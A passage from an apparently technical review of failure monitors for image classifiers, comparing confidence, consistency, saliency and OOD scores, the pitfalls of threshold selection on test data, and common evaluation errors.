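Consistency was more useful where confidence was misleading. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, the networks' average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 38 percentage points. Consistency had an AUROC 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's on the four kinds of noise, but about 0.04 lower on blurred images. Blurring a noisy image removes some of the noise, so if the predicted label changes after blurring, the noise probably caused the original prediction. The score from the blurred copy alone had an AUROC of 0.878 on noisy images, compared with 0.753 for the margin.

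To use this information, a monitor has to learn how much weight to give it. Kalita and Singh fitted the combination on different labelled images and measured its gain over confidence alone on noisy ones:

| Images used to fit the combination | Gain in AUROC on noisy images |
|---|---|
| The same kind of noise | +0.13 |
| Other corruptions, including other kinds of noise | +0.067 |
| Other corruptions, without any noise | +0.002 |
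| Clean images only | +0.009 |

When they left out blur and tested on it, the combination lowered the AUROC by 0.046. The consistency score contained information about errors under noise, but a designer who had not anticipated noise could barely have used it.

The other exception was adversarial attacks. When attacks changed each pixel by at most 2/255, consistency separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for softmax confidence. Softmax confidence fell below chance because the attack makes the network very confident in a wrong label.

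At 8/255, the AUROC was 0.73 for consistency and 0.02 for confidence. This comparison is misleading because a monitor that flagged unusually high confidence would have reached 0.98. Whether a second score is redundant depends on the best possible use of the first, including reversing it. At 2/255, reversing the confidence score gives only 0.63, which makes the gain from consistency more convincing. Measuring how far the network's features moved under the same alterations gave a higher AUROC still, 0.91.

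An attacker who knows about the monitor can also try to keep the wrong label stable. With perturbations limited to 4/255, such attacks reduced the AUROC of consistency to 0.09, but only 6% of them changed the label, compared with 98% of ordinary attacks.

An earlier study of chest X-rays, *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring* (2025), measures how much a network's features change under small, clinically plausible alterations to the image. It reports that this score finds confident errors that confidence and OOD scores miss. In contrast, Kalita and Singh found that label stability gave almost no signal of confident errors. Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, its AUROC was 0.508, compared with 0.773 for the margin. Both results may be right, since features can change without changing the label and the two studies used different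 images. Evaluating the X-ray score within bins of equal confidence would test this.

### A second score at new hospitals

A combination can also fail because the relation between a score and failure changes from place to place. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tested this with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. Highlights outside the chest might suggest an error. The second score was the share of the map's weight inside the chest region, divided by the share of the image that the region covers.

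They trained two networks on X-rays from one US hospital and fitted the combinations there. They then tested the networks and combinations at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions, each on whether one X-ray showed one finding. The first rule used the margin and the agreement between predictions on altered copies, and the second added the saliency score.

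Adding the saliency score never raised the AUROC by more than 0.011, even at the upper end of the confidence intervals. For the convolutional network's positive findings, the AUROC rose by 0.002 at the original hospital but fell by 0.009 at Stanford and 0.023 in Hanoi. After accounting for confidence, findings whose saliency maps concentrated on the chest were wrong slightly more often at the original hospital but less often in Hanoi, so the fitted weight had the wrong sign there.

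The saliency score was nearly independent of confidence. For positive findings, its correlation with the size of the margin was at most 0.15 in either direction. But the score was also nearly useless for predicting errors. Even refitting the rule with labels from Hanoi gave no clear gain (+0.009, confidence interval −0.008 to 0.024).

Missed findings were a partial exception. When Chapagai and colleagues refitted the rule with local labels, saliency raised the AUROC at Stanford by 0.030 for one network and 0.052 for the other. The rule fitted at the original hospital did not produce these gains.

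The confidence intervals show roughly how much data such a test requires. For the convolutional network, the interval for the change in AUROC was 0.025 wide with 480 positive findings, 0.016 with 1,160 and 0.006 with about 10,000. Around half of these findings were wrong. To detect a gain of 0.01, a designer would therefore need thousands of labelled examples if failures are this common, and more if they are rare.

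### Two thresholds and metrics that cannot show a loss

Li and colleagues, in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, report that using two scores consistently works better than using one. Their monitor accepts an image only if its softmax score and its OOD score both pass their thresholds. They call this double scoring (DS) and measure it in two ways.

The first is based on the F1 score, which balances the share of accepted images that are familiar and correctly labelled against the share of familiar images that are accepted and correctly labelled. It simplifies to

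$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{correctly labelled familiar images accepted}}{\text{all images accepted}+\text{all familiar images}}.$$

DS-F1 is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves on the test data. Even a perfect monitor can't reach 100% if the classifier makes errors. On CIFAR-100, where the classifier's accuracy is 77.3%, the limit is 87.2%.

DS-AURC is the corresponding area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better. For each share of familiar images accepted, it uses the pair of thresholds that gives the lowest error rate. The table shows DS-AURC, multiplied by 1,000, for softmax confidence alone and combined with each of four OOD scores. One of these, Gram, compares correlations between an image's features with those in the training data.

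| Score added to softmax confidence | CIFAR-100, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 202.4 | 367.6 | 241.4 | 98.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 201.8 | 355.1 | 226.2 | 77.3 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 197.3 | 334.7 | 229.3 | 79.1 |
| ViM | 198.4 | 321.1 | 231.7 | 81.9 |
| Gram | 201.1 | 313.1 | 240.9 | 97.4 |

On CIFAR-100, adding the best second score lowered the area by 15% for far-OOD images. For near-OOD images, the largest reduction from any score was only 3%, to 196.5. The Mahalanobis distance helped more on ImageNet, lowering the area by 21% for far-OOD images and 6% for near-OOD images. DS-F1 changed much less, rising by at most 2.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.6 points on ImageNet.

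A score that does badly alone, such as Gram, may still add information. On CIFAR-100 with far-OOD images, Gram's single-score area was 548.6, the worst of all the methods, yet the best combination included it.

DS-F1 and DS-AURC cannot show that a second score does harm. Both use the test labels to select the best pair of thresholds, and in one of the available pairs the second threshold accepts everything, which leaves the first score on its own. The result is therefore always at least as good as with one score. Li and colleagues prove this and present it as an advantage, but it makes the measures unsuitable for testing whether a second score helps.

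A random second score would usually appear neutral or helpful. For example, the five invented predictions that illustrated the risk-coverage curve have scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, and the third and fifth are wrong. The best single threshold accepts the first four and has an F1 of 67%. If a random second score is higher for the third prediction than for all three correct ones, a second threshold can remove it and raise the F1 to 75%. This happens in one draw out of four, and otherwise the F1 stays the same.

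The published results show the same effect on a small scale. Pairing softmax confidence with itself lowered the far-OOD area on CIFAR-100 from 368.1 to 367.6, even though a copy adds no information. Luck of this kind is probably too small to explain a drop to 313.1. The thresholds were also tuned on the same OOD images used to test the monitor, which is a more serious problem.

### Fixing the thresholds beforehand

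In a fairer test, Li and colleagues chose thresholds using CIFAR-100 validation images with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, then tested them on new CIFAR-100 images with handwritten digits as the OOD set. They used ReAct as the OOD score, which caps unusually large feature values before computing a score from the logits.

| Monitor | F1, thresholds fixed beforehand | F1, thresholds chosen on the test data |
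|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 24.4% | 27.2% |
| ReAct | 24.9% | 30.3% |
| Both | 26.0% | 31.9% |

The combination beat the better single score by 1.1 points in a comparison that could have shown a loss. This is useful evidence for using two scores, though it comes from one pair of scores and one change of OOD data.

The wrong thresholds made the combination 5.9 points worse, over five times the improvement from adding the second score. The best confidence threshold was 0.93 on the validation data and 0.37 on the test data. Knowing more about the unfamiliar images that will arrive could therefore help more than adding a second score.

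### Comparing with better training

A designer could instead improve the classifier. Li and colleagues propose SURE+, a training method that adds blended and altered images to the training data, averages the network's weights during training, and favours solutions where small changes in the weights do little harm. On CIFAR-100 it raised accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%. The table compares its effect on DS-AURC with that of the best second score. The ImageNet network here is larger than the one in the earlier table.

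| Test | Ordinary training, softmax only | Ordinary training, best second score | SURE+, softmax only | SURE+, best second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 202.4 | 196.5 | 173.5 | 169.0 |
| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 367.6 | 313.1 | 314.0 | 252.9 |
| ImageNet, near-OOD | 168.3 | 146.4 | 156.0 | 144.7 |
| ImageNet, far-OOD | 48.1 | 39.3 | 38.1 | 31.6 |

For near-OOD images on CIFAR-100, better training reduced the area about five times as much as the best second score did. For far-OOD images, the two reductions were similar on both datasets. For near-OOD images on ImageNet, the second score reduced the area more. Combining better training with a second score gave the best result in every row. The gains from second scores are again somewhat optimistic, because the best score and thresholds were selected on the test data.

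### Common evaluation errors

| Error | How it shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the second score only by itself | There are no results for the first score alone and for both together | The invented score with an AUROC of 0.66 adds nothing to confidence |
| Using a weak first score | The gain disappears when softmax confidence takes its place | Consistency beat the energy score by 0.034 on frozen convolutional networks but lost to softmax confidence by 0.057 |
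| Testing OOD detection and calling it failure detection | Accepting a mislabelled familiar image counts as a success | The usual OOD tests that Jaeger and colleagues criticise |
| Choosing thresholds or settings on the test data | The combination never loses, or its results get worse on new data | DS-F1 cannot fall, and FIPER's timestep-wise accuracy on the pretzel task fell by 0.15 with settings chosen on separate runs |
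| Fitting and testing on the same kind of shift | The gain disappears when the fitting data exclude that shift | The gain from consistency under noise fell from 0.13 to 0.002 |
| Pooling groups with different failure rates | The AUROC falls towards 0.5 within each group | In Hanoi, the saliency score's AUROC was 0.62 overall but typically 0.53 for a single finding |
| Changing the model and the score together | There is no result for the new model with the old score | PAGER's comparison with DEUP needed an ablation to separate the two changes |
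| Overlooking a shortcut | A trivial rule does as well as the monitor | An alarm based only on run length had a higher average balanced accuracy than FIPER |
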